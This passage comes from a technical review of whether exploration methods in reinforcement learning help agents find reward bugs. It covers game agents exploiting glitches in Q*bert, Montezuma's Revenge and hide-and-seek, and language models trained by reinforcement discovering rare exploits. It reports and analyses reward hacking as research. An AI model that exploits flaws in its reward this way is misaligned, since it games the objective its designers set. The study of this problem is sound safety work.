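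The agent can receive four possible observations, and the pseudo-count bonus for each one it receives is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times that observation has appeared before. After an inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank, so the agent earns a total bonus of about 200 over 10,000 observations. In play mode it can spread half of its observations over two other labels and earn about 340. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every run of 64 steps or more, all policies that maximise this bonus skip the inspection.

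The result applies to policies that maximise the bonus exactly, with no reward from the environment, so it doesn't predict what a training run would do. It also doesn't contradict the theorem for MBIE-EB, which covers finite environments and a bonus added to real rewards. It shows that a bonus can shrink at the textbook rate of 1/√n and still measure the wrong thing. If testing the faulty sensor meant giving up a lively display, an agent that followed such a bonus would leave it untested.

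A bonus for information gain, meaning how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the environment, leads the agent to choose the inspection in this example over any finite run. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such bonuses fade to zero once the agent is certain enough, even with noise. Their bonuses also cover uncertainty about the reward, so a sensor that looks familiar but has an unknown reading would still earn a bonus. However, Bellemare and colleagues show that the immediate information gain is at most 1/N̂, which Kolter and Ng's result implies is too small for a PAC-MDP guarantee in a table. Planning for total future information gain avoids this objection but is much harder to compute.

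### Bonuses that start afresh in every episode

Some newer bonuses reward what is new within the current episode. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, study two of them. E3B gives

i = φ(o)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o)

where o is the current observation and C adds up φφᵀ over the earlier observations of the same episode, plus a multiple of the identity matrix. LSVI-UCB, the algorithm for linear MDPs, uses nearly the same expression. But it takes the square root, and its matrix grows over the whole run. E3B's bonus for a repeated observation therefore falls like 1/n within an episode, which is too fast for the proofs, and then returns to full size at the start of the next one.

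A bonus that never fades can change which policy is best. Suppose the ten rooms have one feature each, C starts every episode as the identity matrix, and the bonus has a weight of 0.03, as in Malegaonkar and colleagues. Walking through ten different rooms then earns a bonus of 0.30 in every episode, and staying in room 1 earns 0.088. Without the bonus, a sensor that wrongly gives a reward of 0.3 has a gain of zero, because work gives 0.5. With the bonus, the walk to the sensor earns a total of 0.60 and work earns 0.588, so the agent does best by exploiting a bug that it would otherwise have tried and dropped.

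NovelD's bonus is the increase in RND's lifelong novelty from one observation to the next, or zero if there is no increase. The agent receives it only on its first visit to an observation in each episode. The bonus therefore mainly rewards moving from familiar observations to less familiar ones. It shrinks as RND's prediction error shrinks, but nobody has proved how fast.

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested each bonus with five kinds of memory network and one network without memory, running each combination ten times. In one task, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid by trial and error. It returns to the start whenever it steps off, but the path stays the same. E3B raised the success rate of one memory network (GatedDeltaNet) from 17 to 63 percent, but it raised that of another (an LSTM) only from 14 to 17 percent. The success rate of the network without memory fell from 6 percent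 to zero. In a third of the settings, where the agent watches a fixed sequence and repeats it, neither bonus made any real difference. So a bonus can bring an agent to a history-dependent bug, but the agent also needs the memory to exploit it.

One variant resembles the choice in the ten rooms. It subtracts 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, which leaves the best policy unchanged because a perfect agent never steps off. Without a bonus, all six networks stopped exploring and their success rate was zero. Both bonuses restored GatedDeltaNet's success rate to nearly 60 percent, even though NovelD's bonus per step was only 0.3 times the penalty. So a small penalty on exploration can keep an ordinary agent from finding a large reward, and a bonus with no guarantee can be enough for the agent to find it.

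### Randomised value functions

Bootstrapped DQN uses no bonus. It trains several value networks on different samples of the data and picks one at random to follow for each episode, much like Thompson sampling. A later version adds a fixed random function to each network so that their estimates still differ where there is little data. Bootstrapped DQN developed from RLSVI, a tabular method with a regret guarantee, but Rashid and colleagues point out that this guarantee bounds regret averaged over a prior distribution of environments. If the prior gives the faulty building a probability of 1 in 1,000, regret in that building can be 1,000 times the bound without violating the guarantee.

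The deep version also uses only a few networks. If each of ten networks independently has a 10 percent chance of overrating the walk to room 10, the chance that none does is 35 percent. Thompson sampling would make a fresh draw before the next episode, but these networks keep the random functions they started with. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, the deep version did poorly in the maze and better in Montezuma's Revenge, though well below OPIQ.

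### Why random exploration often does as well

Each of these results tests a bonus in a particular agent, and the agent matters a great deal. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) put pseudo-counts, ICM and RND into the same agent, Rainbow, an improved DQN. They trained each for 200 million frames and tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. The baseline was ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames.

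On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy did poorly, the bonuses reliably reached 2,500 points, and the oldest of them, pseudo-counts with a simple density model, reached 5,000. But on five of six hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. On the easier games, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on all but one, and RND and ICM only matched ε-greedy. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that much of the reported progress on hard games came from better learning algorithms. The comparison is a little unfair to RND, which was trained on a tenth as many frames as in Burda and colleagues' experiments and without their other techniques.

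Random exploration can find the sensor when there are few rooms. If the same schedule were applied to a million steps in the ten rooms, and "back" always looked best, the agent would still set off the sensor about nine times while ε was falling. With 50 rooms, the expected number of times is less than one trillionth.

Laidlaw and colleagues separate such cases with a measure called the effective horizon. Their algorithm GORP tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. For episodes of T steps with A actions, this takes about T²·A^k·m steps. The effective horizon H is defined by A^H = A^k·m, using the k and m that give the smallest product while still letting GORP find the best policy. When H is small, looking a few steps ahead and then acting at random is enough to find that policy.

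The ten-room example has the worst possible value on this measure. After eight "rights", a random continuation reaches the sensor a quarter of the time, which is still worth less than eight steps of work. After nine, walking right is better, but by so little that detecting the difference takes hundreds of continuations. Trying all 1,024 full sequences takes fewer samples, so H is 10, the length of the whole episode. If every "right" also gave a reward of 0.1, looking one step ahead would be enough, so an agent needs no directed exploration to find a bug that a series of rewards leads to.

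Laidlaw and colleagues tested PPO in 155 benchmark environments. It found the best policy within 5 million steps in 80 of the 104 where one step of lookahead is enough, and in 15 of the other 51. Their bounds based on the effective horizon also predicted the performance of PPO and DQN better than earlier bounds did. All the environments have fixed outcomes and episodes of at most 200 steps, so it is less clear how well the effective horizon predicts performance in noisy or longer tasks.

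### Which requirement fails for each method

None of the deep methods inherits the guarantee, so the limits calculated earlier, such as a 9 percent chance of missing the sensor after a million episodes, do not apply to them. The methods fail in different ways. In the table, "missed" means that nothing forces the agent to visit a region, though it may still get there by luck or by following a trail of rewards.

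| Method | Requirement that fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts added to the reward | Untried actions start too low, and lookalikes share a count | Missed regions; slower discovery if only the density model's learning rate is wrong |
| Hashing counts added to the reward | Untried actions start too low, and different states can share a code | Missed regions |
| OPIQ | None in a table; with images, the counts may merge different states | Missed where the counts merge |
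| Prediction error, including ICM | The bonus doesn't shrink where outcomes are random | Missed if the agent settles beside the noise, otherwise slower discovery |
| RND | Untried actions start too low, distant bonuses hardly count, and the rate of shrinking is unproved | Slower discovery nearby, missed regions behind long or costly detours |
| E3B | The bonus shrinks too fast within an episode and not at all across episodes | Repeated exploration that may never settle on the best policy |
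| NovelD | The rate of shrinking is unproved, and the bonus may fade before the agent has learned enough | Missed regions once the bonus has faded |
| Bootstrapped DQN | A small set of networks may contain none that is optimistic | Missed regions |

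## Have exploring agents in fact found bugs?

None of the deep methods has a guarantee, so the only way to tell whether they find bugs is to look at what they have found. Most of the evidence comes from video games, which are easy to run millions of times and whose makers want to find faults before players do.

### Curious agents as game testers

At the games company Electronic Arts, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a map 500 metres square with lifts, climbable walls and long sequences of jumps, and planted faults in it. They trained 320 agents in parallel, and the only reward was a novelty bonus of

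0.5 × (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of visits that the agents had made to roughly the same spot, within about five metres. After each minute of play, an agent restarted from a spot that some agent had already reached, more often one with few visits. The baseline agents moved at random but restarted by the same rule, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning to seek novelty. The curious agents covered about 90 percent of the map in around 24 hours, while the random ones reached only the easily accessible parts.

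The curious agents walked out of the map through a wall segment that lacked a collision box, and found all the surfaces the designers had planted to freeze a player in place. They also found faults nobody had planted, including a gap where the physics engine threw the character into the sky and a sloping corner that let agents climb a platform without taking the lift. Gordillo and colleagues do not report how many faults either kind of agent found in total.

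*CCPT* (Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues, 2022) does give counts. The team used a similar map with planted faults and four hard-to-reach goal areas, and recorded six expert demonstrations of the intended route to each area. Their method, CCPT, rewards an agent partly for novelty, measured with RND, and partly for imitating the demonstrations. The balance between the two changes at random from episode to episode.

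| Reward | States visited (millions) | Faults found | Faults the method flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Novelty and imitation in fixed proportions | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

Curiosity helped, since imitation alone found only one fault. But the agents that explored the most area did not find the most faults. The difference between 13 and 10 faults may be chance, because the counts have no measure of variation between runs. Novelty alone also does little to identify a fault, since a hole in a wall is new in the same way as any other unvisited corner. Sestini and colleagues add that CCPT can miss faults far from the demonstrated routes.

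*Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) compared a team of curious agents with a single curious agent on several levels of a 3D game. The team achieved higher coverage by three criteria and took less time.

A hole in a level is a reward bug only if going through it brings reward that the designers would not have given. Gordillo and colleagues rewarded their agents only for novelty, so going through a missing wall earned no more than reaching any other new place. In Sestini and colleagues' map, agents received 10 points for every step they spent in the active goal area, so a shortcut through a wall that saved 50 steps would have earned them an extra 500 points. That would have been a reward bug if the designers wanted only arrivals by the main entrance to count. Sestini and colleagues counted the faults but not the reward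 they brought.

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study on the ice hockey game NHL26, targets reward bugs more directly. It looks for exploits that let an agent score on a high percentage of attempts, and it tries to train agents that behave differently from one another while still scoring that often. An agent that merely visited every part of the rink could miss such an exploit.

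### A bug in Q*bert

The best-known reward bugs in games came from searches that added no novelty bonus to the reward. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (*Back to Basics*, 2018) found one in Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. They used an evolution strategy, which changes a network at random and keeps the changes that score well. In each round they made 798 copies of a network with 1.7 million parameters, added different random noise to each, let every copy play one game, and took a weighted average of the 50 best. Each copy kept the same altered parameters for a whole game, so it behaved consistently, unlike an agent that randomizes its actions at every step.

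One agent finished the first level and then began jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next round, but the platforms started to blink and the agent quickly collected close to a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. The same agent failed to exploit the bug in 22 of 30 evaluation games that differed only in their starting conditions.

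They ran the algorithm three times on Q*bert, each time on 400 processors for ten hours, and only one run ended with this score. At an early checkpoint, after at most two hours, no run had averaged more than 8,000 points. Three runs of OpenAI's evolution strategy, with the same computing resources, never averaged more than 12,775. Neither algorithm had a novelty bonus, so the comparison doesn't test directed exploration. The three failures are also weak evidence that OpenAI's strategy would keep missing the bug, since a method that found it in 63 percent of runs would still miss it three times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

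### Two bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

The evidence for directed search is stronger in Montezuma's Revenge. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a search that shrinks each frame to an 11-by-8 image in a few shades of grey. The search keeps an archive of the different images it has found, with a saved copy of the game for each. It picks an image from the archive, preferring ones that look promising, such as those it has rarely visited. It then reloads the saved game and takes random actions for 100 steps. This phase uses no neural network or bonus.

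In the ten rooms, a program that saved its place after every "right" and reloaded after every "back" would set off the faulty sensor after about 20 random moves on average. Without saving, the coin-tossing agent needs about 1,024 episodes.

The search found a little-known bug called the treasure room curse. The last room of a level contains gems worth 1,000 points each, and the game normally moves the player on after a while. A particular sequence of actions lets the agent stay there indefinitely while new gems keep appearing. Of 100 runs, 57 solved the first level within 1.2 billion frames, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. The successful runs took 640 million frames on average to solve the level, or about 11 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores.

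Agents without directed exploration would almost certainly have missed this bug. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), passing the first level requires visiting at least 15 of its 24 rooms. Bellemare and colleagues' agent without a bonus had seen only two rooms after 50 million frames. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, PPO without a bonus scored far too little to have been collecting endless gems, and even RND rarely saved the keys it needed to finish the level. However, the comparison is unequal because these agents could not reload a saved game.

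How a search chooses where to return also affects how much it exploits a bug. A second version of Go-Explore had access to the current level number and tended to continue from the highest level reached. It spent less time in the treasure room, and its best scores came from solving many levels.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) was the first to document another bug, much closer to the start. Its search runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions. When the agent dies in one copy, the search replaces that copy with a duplicate of the highest-scoring survivor, breaking ties in favour of the one whose state is least familiar, as measured by RND's prediction error. This error therefore guides the search but is not part of the reward.

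In the middle room of each level, an agent carrying a key can jump left from a rope onto the platform of a rolling skull. It then loses the key and receives a reward, as if it had opened a door. A new key appears in the first room after a while, so the agent can repeat this forever. Because the search always favours the highest score, it then stays in the level. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a check that detects the jump and treats the copy that made it as dead, which let the search continue.

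They also ran the search without the RND signal, choosing at random among the surviving copies, and it failed to complete the first level. This is evidence that directed search helps find deep bugs, such as the treasure room curse. It doesn't show that finding the glitch in the middle room required directed search, because an agent can reach that room without completing the level and they measured only score.

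### Hide-and-seek

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, competition between two teams drove the agents' exploration. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained the teams against each other with PPO. The seekers received 1 point at each step when they could see a hider and lost 1 point otherwise, and the hiders received the opposite. Agents could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place, but they received no reward for touching them.

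The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. After 380 million episodes, or about 91 billion steps, the seekers discovered how to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it moved the box too. Baker and colleagues list this "box surfing" among several unwanted exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment. In another, hiders ran away from the play area behind a shield of boxes.

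Box surfing became much more useful to the seekers once the hiders had locked the ramps away, because until then the seekers had an easier way in. What an agent gains from a bug can therefore rise as its opponents improve, and the agent may need to discover the bug long after it last tried something similar. The theorems for a fixed environment don't cover this case.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents with count-based bonuses and with RND in the same kind of world, but compared how far the agents and boxes moved, not which exploits the agents found. Agents rewarded for new box positions moved the boxes a lot, but they moved them much less when the counts also included details such as rotation and velocity. An agent with a count-based bonus might have found box surfing sooner or never, depending on what the bonus counted.

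### Bugs that nobody reports

These cases show that wide search can find reward bugs, but they can't show how often it does. If 50 teams each train an agent with a 2 percent chance of finding a certain bug, the chance that at least one team finds it is 64 percent, and readers will probably hear only about the teams that found it. *Go-Explore* is unusual in reporting how many runs exploited the bug and how many didn't.

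People also notice bugs mainly through extraordinary scores. A million points in Q*bert is hard to miss, but an exploit that added 5 percent to a score would look like skilful play. Even when a trick is obvious, deciding whether it is a bug may require a judgement about what the designers intended. Some of Mhammedi and Cohan's best agents wait near the first room of Montezuma's Revenge for the key to reappear, and the paper treats this as a feature of the game.

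Some faults stay hidden because no agent gets far enough to trigger them. *First return, then explore* (2020), on a later version of Go-Explore, reports that the score in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over after a million points, which the standard Atari software treats as a reward of minus one million. No earlier method had scored high enough to trigger this. The error makes the implemented reward too low, so it isn't a reward bug, but an error in the agent's favour that was equally hard to reach would have stayed hidden for just as long.

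Once researchers know about a bug, they often remove its effects from the published results. Before training its final agents, the Go-Explore team discarded routes that used the treasure room curse. Mhammedi and Cohan discarded any evaluation game with 30 consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. This makes the scores a better measure of how well agents play, but it also makes it harder to tell how often agents exploit the bug.

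### An experiment with planted bugs

None of these studies varies only the exploration method and counts the reward bugs found. Sestini and colleagues come closest, but they count faults in a single level. To settle the question, researchers could plant reward bugs, so that they would know how many there were, how deep each one lay and how much reward it gave.

The ten rooms suggest a suitable range of depths. Let the number of rooms vary, with episodes just long enough to set off the faulty sensor in the last one, and adjust the work so that an episode of it always pays 0.5. The gain then stays at 0.5 while the depth changes:

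| Rooms | Chance that coin tossing sets off the sensor in 10,000 episodes | Most episodes in which R-max (m = 1) explores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99.99% | 10 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 20 |
| 15 | 26% | 30 |
| 20 | 0.9% | 40 |

An experiment should include bugs at a range of depths, because every method would look good if all the bugs were shallow, and every practical method might look bad if they were all very deep. Bugs at the same depth could have different gains, including some with a gain of zero, which a good learner should try and then abandon. Some bugs should have a trail of small rewards leading to them, and others should require a detour that gives up reward. Some faulty sensors should look exactly like working ones.

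Each method should use the same underlying learning algorithm, as in Ali Taïga and colleagues' comparison of bonuses, and the same number of frames. The methods could include ε-greedy, pseudo-counts, RND, OPIQ and an episodic bonus. Researchers should tune them on levels without planted bugs, since tuning on the test levels would favour whichever method they tuned most. They should also let either all of the methods reload saved games or none of them, just as Gordillo and colleagues gave their random agents the same restarts as the curious ones.

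The environment should record each time an agent triggers a bug, because a small exploit may not be visible in the score. The most important results are the number of frames before the first trigger and the share of episodes that use the bug at the end of training. An agent can stumble on a bug without learning to use it, and the Q*bert agent could not use its bug reliably even after learning how. An otherwise identical level without the bug would show whether a method also learns the intended task.

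Three runs per method would be too few. If one method finds a bug in 60 percent of runs and another finds it in 20 percent, researchers would need about 23 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Given the bonuses' known weaknesses, pseudo-counts should do worse when the faulty sensor looks like many working ones, and RND should do worse as the detour gets longer. ε-greedy should find nearly every bug that has a trail of rewards leading to it. Such an experiment could refute these predictions. If ε-greedy also found the deep bugs without a trail as often as the other methods did, the choice of exploration method would matter much less in practice than the theory suggests.

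## Does the argument reach language models trained by reinforcement?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. In the ten rooms, the action "back" returned the agent to a state it had already visited, but text has no such action. Every new token leads to a state that the model can't reach any other way, so visit counts are almost always zero and a bonus based on them would be the same everywhere.

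Reinforcement learning still works on language models because the model has already learned from a huge amount of text which tokens are likely to come next. Most of its exploration comes from sampling tokens according to these probabilities.

### Sampling from the pretrained model

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the usual training loop. The model receives a prompt and produces several responses at random, according to its own probabilities. A reward function scores only these responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

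In the ten rooms, this is like replacing the fair coin with a loaded one. An agent that starts out going "right" 90 percent of the time sets off the faulty sensor in 35 percent of episodes. One that starts out going "right" 10 percent of the time needs ten billion episodes on average to set it off, compared with 1,024 for the fair coin.

An exploit that the model produces with probability 10⁻⁶ per sample has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a million samples. At 10⁻¹², the chance is one in a million. Many experiments draw far fewer than a million samples. The 325 coding runs in *SimHack* averaged about 59,000 samples each, so the 10⁻⁶ exploit would have about a 6 percent chance of appearing in a run of that length.

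Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation. They measured how often each model produced it in 10,000 samples, before and after training:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, first taught the quotation | 42.8% | 100.0% |

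The last two rows show the same model with different starting probabilities. The middle rows suggest that sampling the quotation once isn't enough. At 0.48 percent, the quotation comes up about once in 208 samples, so it very probably appeared during the run, but training still stalled at 10 percent.

Smaller rewards along the way change the result, as they did in the ten rooms. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 percent. On a competition mathematics problem, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 4 percent to 10 percent when only the right answer counted, and to 92 percent with credit for intermediate steps. A model may therefore still learn an exploit that it almost never produces in full, if partial versions also score well.

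In theoretical work, a pretrained model's coverage is the probability it gives to good responses. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed, and that next-token prediction tends to produce it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly increases the frequency of successful behaviour that the model could already produce. If "good" means "scores well", both claims apply to exploits as much as to honest solutions.

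### A penalty that changes what a bug is worth

Training often includes a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. The objective is then

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the responses that π gives. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. The policy with the highest penalised reward gives each response y a probability proportional to

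π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose an exploit earns 1, every other response earns 0.5, and the pretrained model produces the exploit with probability 10⁻⁶. With β = 0.02, the best penalised policy uses the exploit almost always, at odds of 72,000 to 1. With β = 0.1, it uses the exploit about 1.5 times in 10,000. The exploit gains 0.5 in plain reward, but in penalised reward it gains 0.22 in the first case and 0.000015 in the second. An algorithm with a perfect guarantee for penalised reward could therefore leave the exploit unused in the second case.

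| Starting probability of the exploit | Chance of appearing in a million samples | β below which the best penalised policy uses it more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Nearly 100% | 0.072 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% | 0.036 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 0.024 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 0.018 |

The last column falls much more slowly than the middle one. A modest reduction in β makes a very rare exploit worth using, but hardly helps the model find it. The middle column is also calculated as if the starting probability stayed fixed, but in practice every update changes the probabilities of many responses at once.

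### Exploratory preference optimisation

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds optimism to a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It has no separate reward model and instead treats β ln(π/π_ref) as a response's implicit reward. In the online version, the current model generates new pairs in each round.

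Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail even with only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a starting model for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. That period lasts about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. The starting model gives the better response so little probability that DPO may never sample it.

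Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the loss that DPO minimises:

α · Σ ln π(ỹ)

The sum runs over responses ỹ written by the starting model, and α sets the strength of the optimism. Minimising this term lowers the probability of the starting model's typical responses, which leaves more probability for other responses. Giving less implicit reward to responses whose true reward is fixed also amounts to assuming that the best achievable value is higher. The preference data counteract this optimism wherever they provide evidence.

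XPO's guarantee is that, with high probability, the best policy it produces comes within ε of the highest penalised reward after a number of rounds of order

C · ln|Π| / ε²

ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the range of the rewards. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class and C is its coverability, one of the complexity measures for large state spaces. The proof makes three main assumptions:

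- The class contains the best penalised policy.
- No policy in the class makes any response more than e^(Vmax/β) times as likely, or as unlikely, as the starting model does, for some constant Vmax.
- The preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference in their rewards.

The starting model doesn't need good coverage. If the raters wrongly prefer some kind of response, and producing it raises the penalised reward by more than ε, XPO has to find such responses.

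How soon it must do so depends on C. In the two-response example, C is at most 2, so XPO avoids DPO's exponential delay. But C would be close to the number of possible responses if, for each one, the class contained a policy that nearly always gives it. The second assumption limits C to about e^(Vmax/β), which is still 5 × 10²¹ for Vmax = 1 and β = 0.02. As with the lone faulty sensor among lookalikes, the guarantee is much less informative for an isolated exploit than for one that follows a pattern.

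The theorem also assumes that a computer can minimise the loss, which is difficult because the added term makes the loss non-convex. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with XPO for three rounds. The model scored 29.4 on one chat benchmark and 27.2 on another, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. Xie and colleagues warn that scores can differ by 3 to 4 points between repeated runs, which is more than either improvement.

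### Bonuses that fail to be optimistic

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that some bonuses for language models don't encourage exploration at all. Their test for optimism is whether a bonus pushes up the probability of a response more strongly the less often earlier policies have produced it. In practice they use the starting model in place of the earlier policies.

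Li and colleagues apply the test to a bonus they attribute to Zhang and colleagues and to Cen and colleagues. With this bonus, the reward model is trained to fit the preference data and also to make the best achievable penalised reward as high as possible. Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, this produces the same set of policies as training without a bonus, because preferences depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response raises the best achievable penalised reward by 10 without changing the fit to the data or the best policy.

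With some other penalties, the bonus does harm. When the penalty is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, the bonus becomes the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the starting model's responses. This average is highest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus pulls the model back toward π_ref. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad family of penalties.

XPO's term has the opposite sign, so it lowers the probability of the starting model's responses. It also passes their test, because its push on the probability of a response y is −π_ref(y)/π(y), which becomes more negative the more often the starting model gives that response. The proof of failure therefore doesn't apply to XPO as Xie and colleagues define it.

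Li and colleagues prove that their General Exploratory Bonus passes the test for the whole family of penalties. It passes because it makes the reward depend on the starting model in a way that offsets the penalty's pull towards that model. In their experiments, the bonus generally did better than training without one, and it drew more samples from regions that the starting model rarely visits. But the test covers only the direction of the bonus's push, not its size or how fast it fades, so passing it is a much weaker guarantee than a regret bound.

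### What coverage saves

XPO can do without good coverage if we count only the rewards it has to collect. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count computation separately, as the number of responses that an algorithm has to sample from the model. They study policies of the form

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(θ·φ(y)/β)

where φ(y) is a list of d features and θ a list of weights. They measure coverage by a coefficient C*, the largest factor by which the best penalised policy makes any response more likely than the starting model does. For an exploit with a starting probability of 10⁻⁶ that the best policy uses nearly always, C* is about a million.

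Their lower bound says that, in the worst case, any algorithm must either collect rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C* }

In the hard case, one hidden response earns a high reward. The algorithm can search through the weights by brute force or keep sampling from the starting model until the response turns up. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, the first two terms are both about 7 × 10¹⁰. For the exploit with probability 10⁻⁶, C* is the smallest term, so the algorithm needs on the order of a million samples, the same as simple repeated sampling. Optimism can greatly reduce the number of rewards the algorithm needs, but in this worst case the algorithm still has to do the sampling.

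Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, achieves both kinds of efficiency when coverage is good:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the starting model and asks for their rewards only if their features differ in a direction on which it has little data. LSVI-UCB uses nearly the same test to set its bonuses.
2. It fits a reward model to these data and samples more responses in proportion to how well the reward model rates them. Where the first stage left a direction uncertain, it sets the estimated difference in reward to zero.

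The number of rewards is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε regardless of coverage, while the number of samples grows in proportion to C*. The second step makes the algorithm cautious where R-max would be optimistic. Caution works here because, with good coverage, the starting model has already produced something resembling nearly everything the best policy would do.

They also prove that no algorithm can be efficient in both senses if it explores only with policies of the form above, as methods that add a bonus to the training loss typically do. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by drawing extra samples for each response it generates and rejecting most of them.

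An algorithm can do better if it can return to a partly written response and try different continuations. Under a further assumption about the form of the best policy, the work required then depends on coverage per token instead of per response. If an exploit is 12 tokens long and the starting model gives each correct token a 10 percent probability, the whole sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹², but no single token needs to become more than ten times as likely. Go-Explore gained a similar advantage in Montezuma's Revenge by reloading saved games.

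### Does a novelty bonus help in practice?

None of these theoretical papers planted reward bugs in a language model's training and counted how many each method found. The closest evidence concerns new abilities. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, and counted a question as solvable if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. The hardest questions needed two searches, the second depending on what the first had found. Of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. Imitating expert solutions to the same training questions lowered the number to 73.

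Failing 64 times doesn't prove that the original model could never succeed. If it answered a question correctly 1 percent of the time, it would still fail all 64 attempts in 53 percent of such tests. The five gains could therefore be answers that the model already produced, but rarely, before training.

Zhai and colleagues also trained a version with a novelty bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that hadn't yet appeared in the current training batch. The bonus expanded the model's abilities less than plain reward did, but its run was cut short, so the comparison is weak. Another reason for caution is that the bonus rewards variety in what the model retrieves, while plain reward mostly improved how the model used what it had retrieved. The record of retrieved sets also resets with every batch, so the bonus may not fade as the model learns.

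### Exploration as a way out of a hack

More exploration can also lead a model away from behaviour that its designers consider a hack. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and rewarded it for how well the top ten results matched the question. Models trained this way tend to copy the original query. Copying already scores well and many sensible rewrites score worse, so a model that tries a few rewrites soon goes back to copying.

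They tried two remedies on a set of multi-step questions. The first was to replace the prompt, which told the model to keep the query if it couldn't improve it, with one that encourages new wordings. The second was a small reward penalty for copying the query exactly.

| Training | Retrieval score | Share of queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Exploratory prompt | 0.694 | 95.1% |
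| Exploratory prompt and penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The prompt accounts for the whole improvement. The penalty made copying rarer but slightly lowered the score, probably because some queries were already as good as they could be. The penalty also changes the reward, and neither it nor the prompt is a novelty bonus.

Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, but it isn't a reward bug with a positive gain, because the unchanged queries scored 0.663 and the best version of their method scored 0.696 on the same measure. Copying was a local optimum, which means that small changes to the policy made it worse, although a very different policy was better. Exploration helps here because the behaviour the designers want also has the higher implemented reward. When an exploit has the higher reward, as with the faulty sensor, the same exploration leads the model towards the exploit.

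### How reward hacks first appear in training

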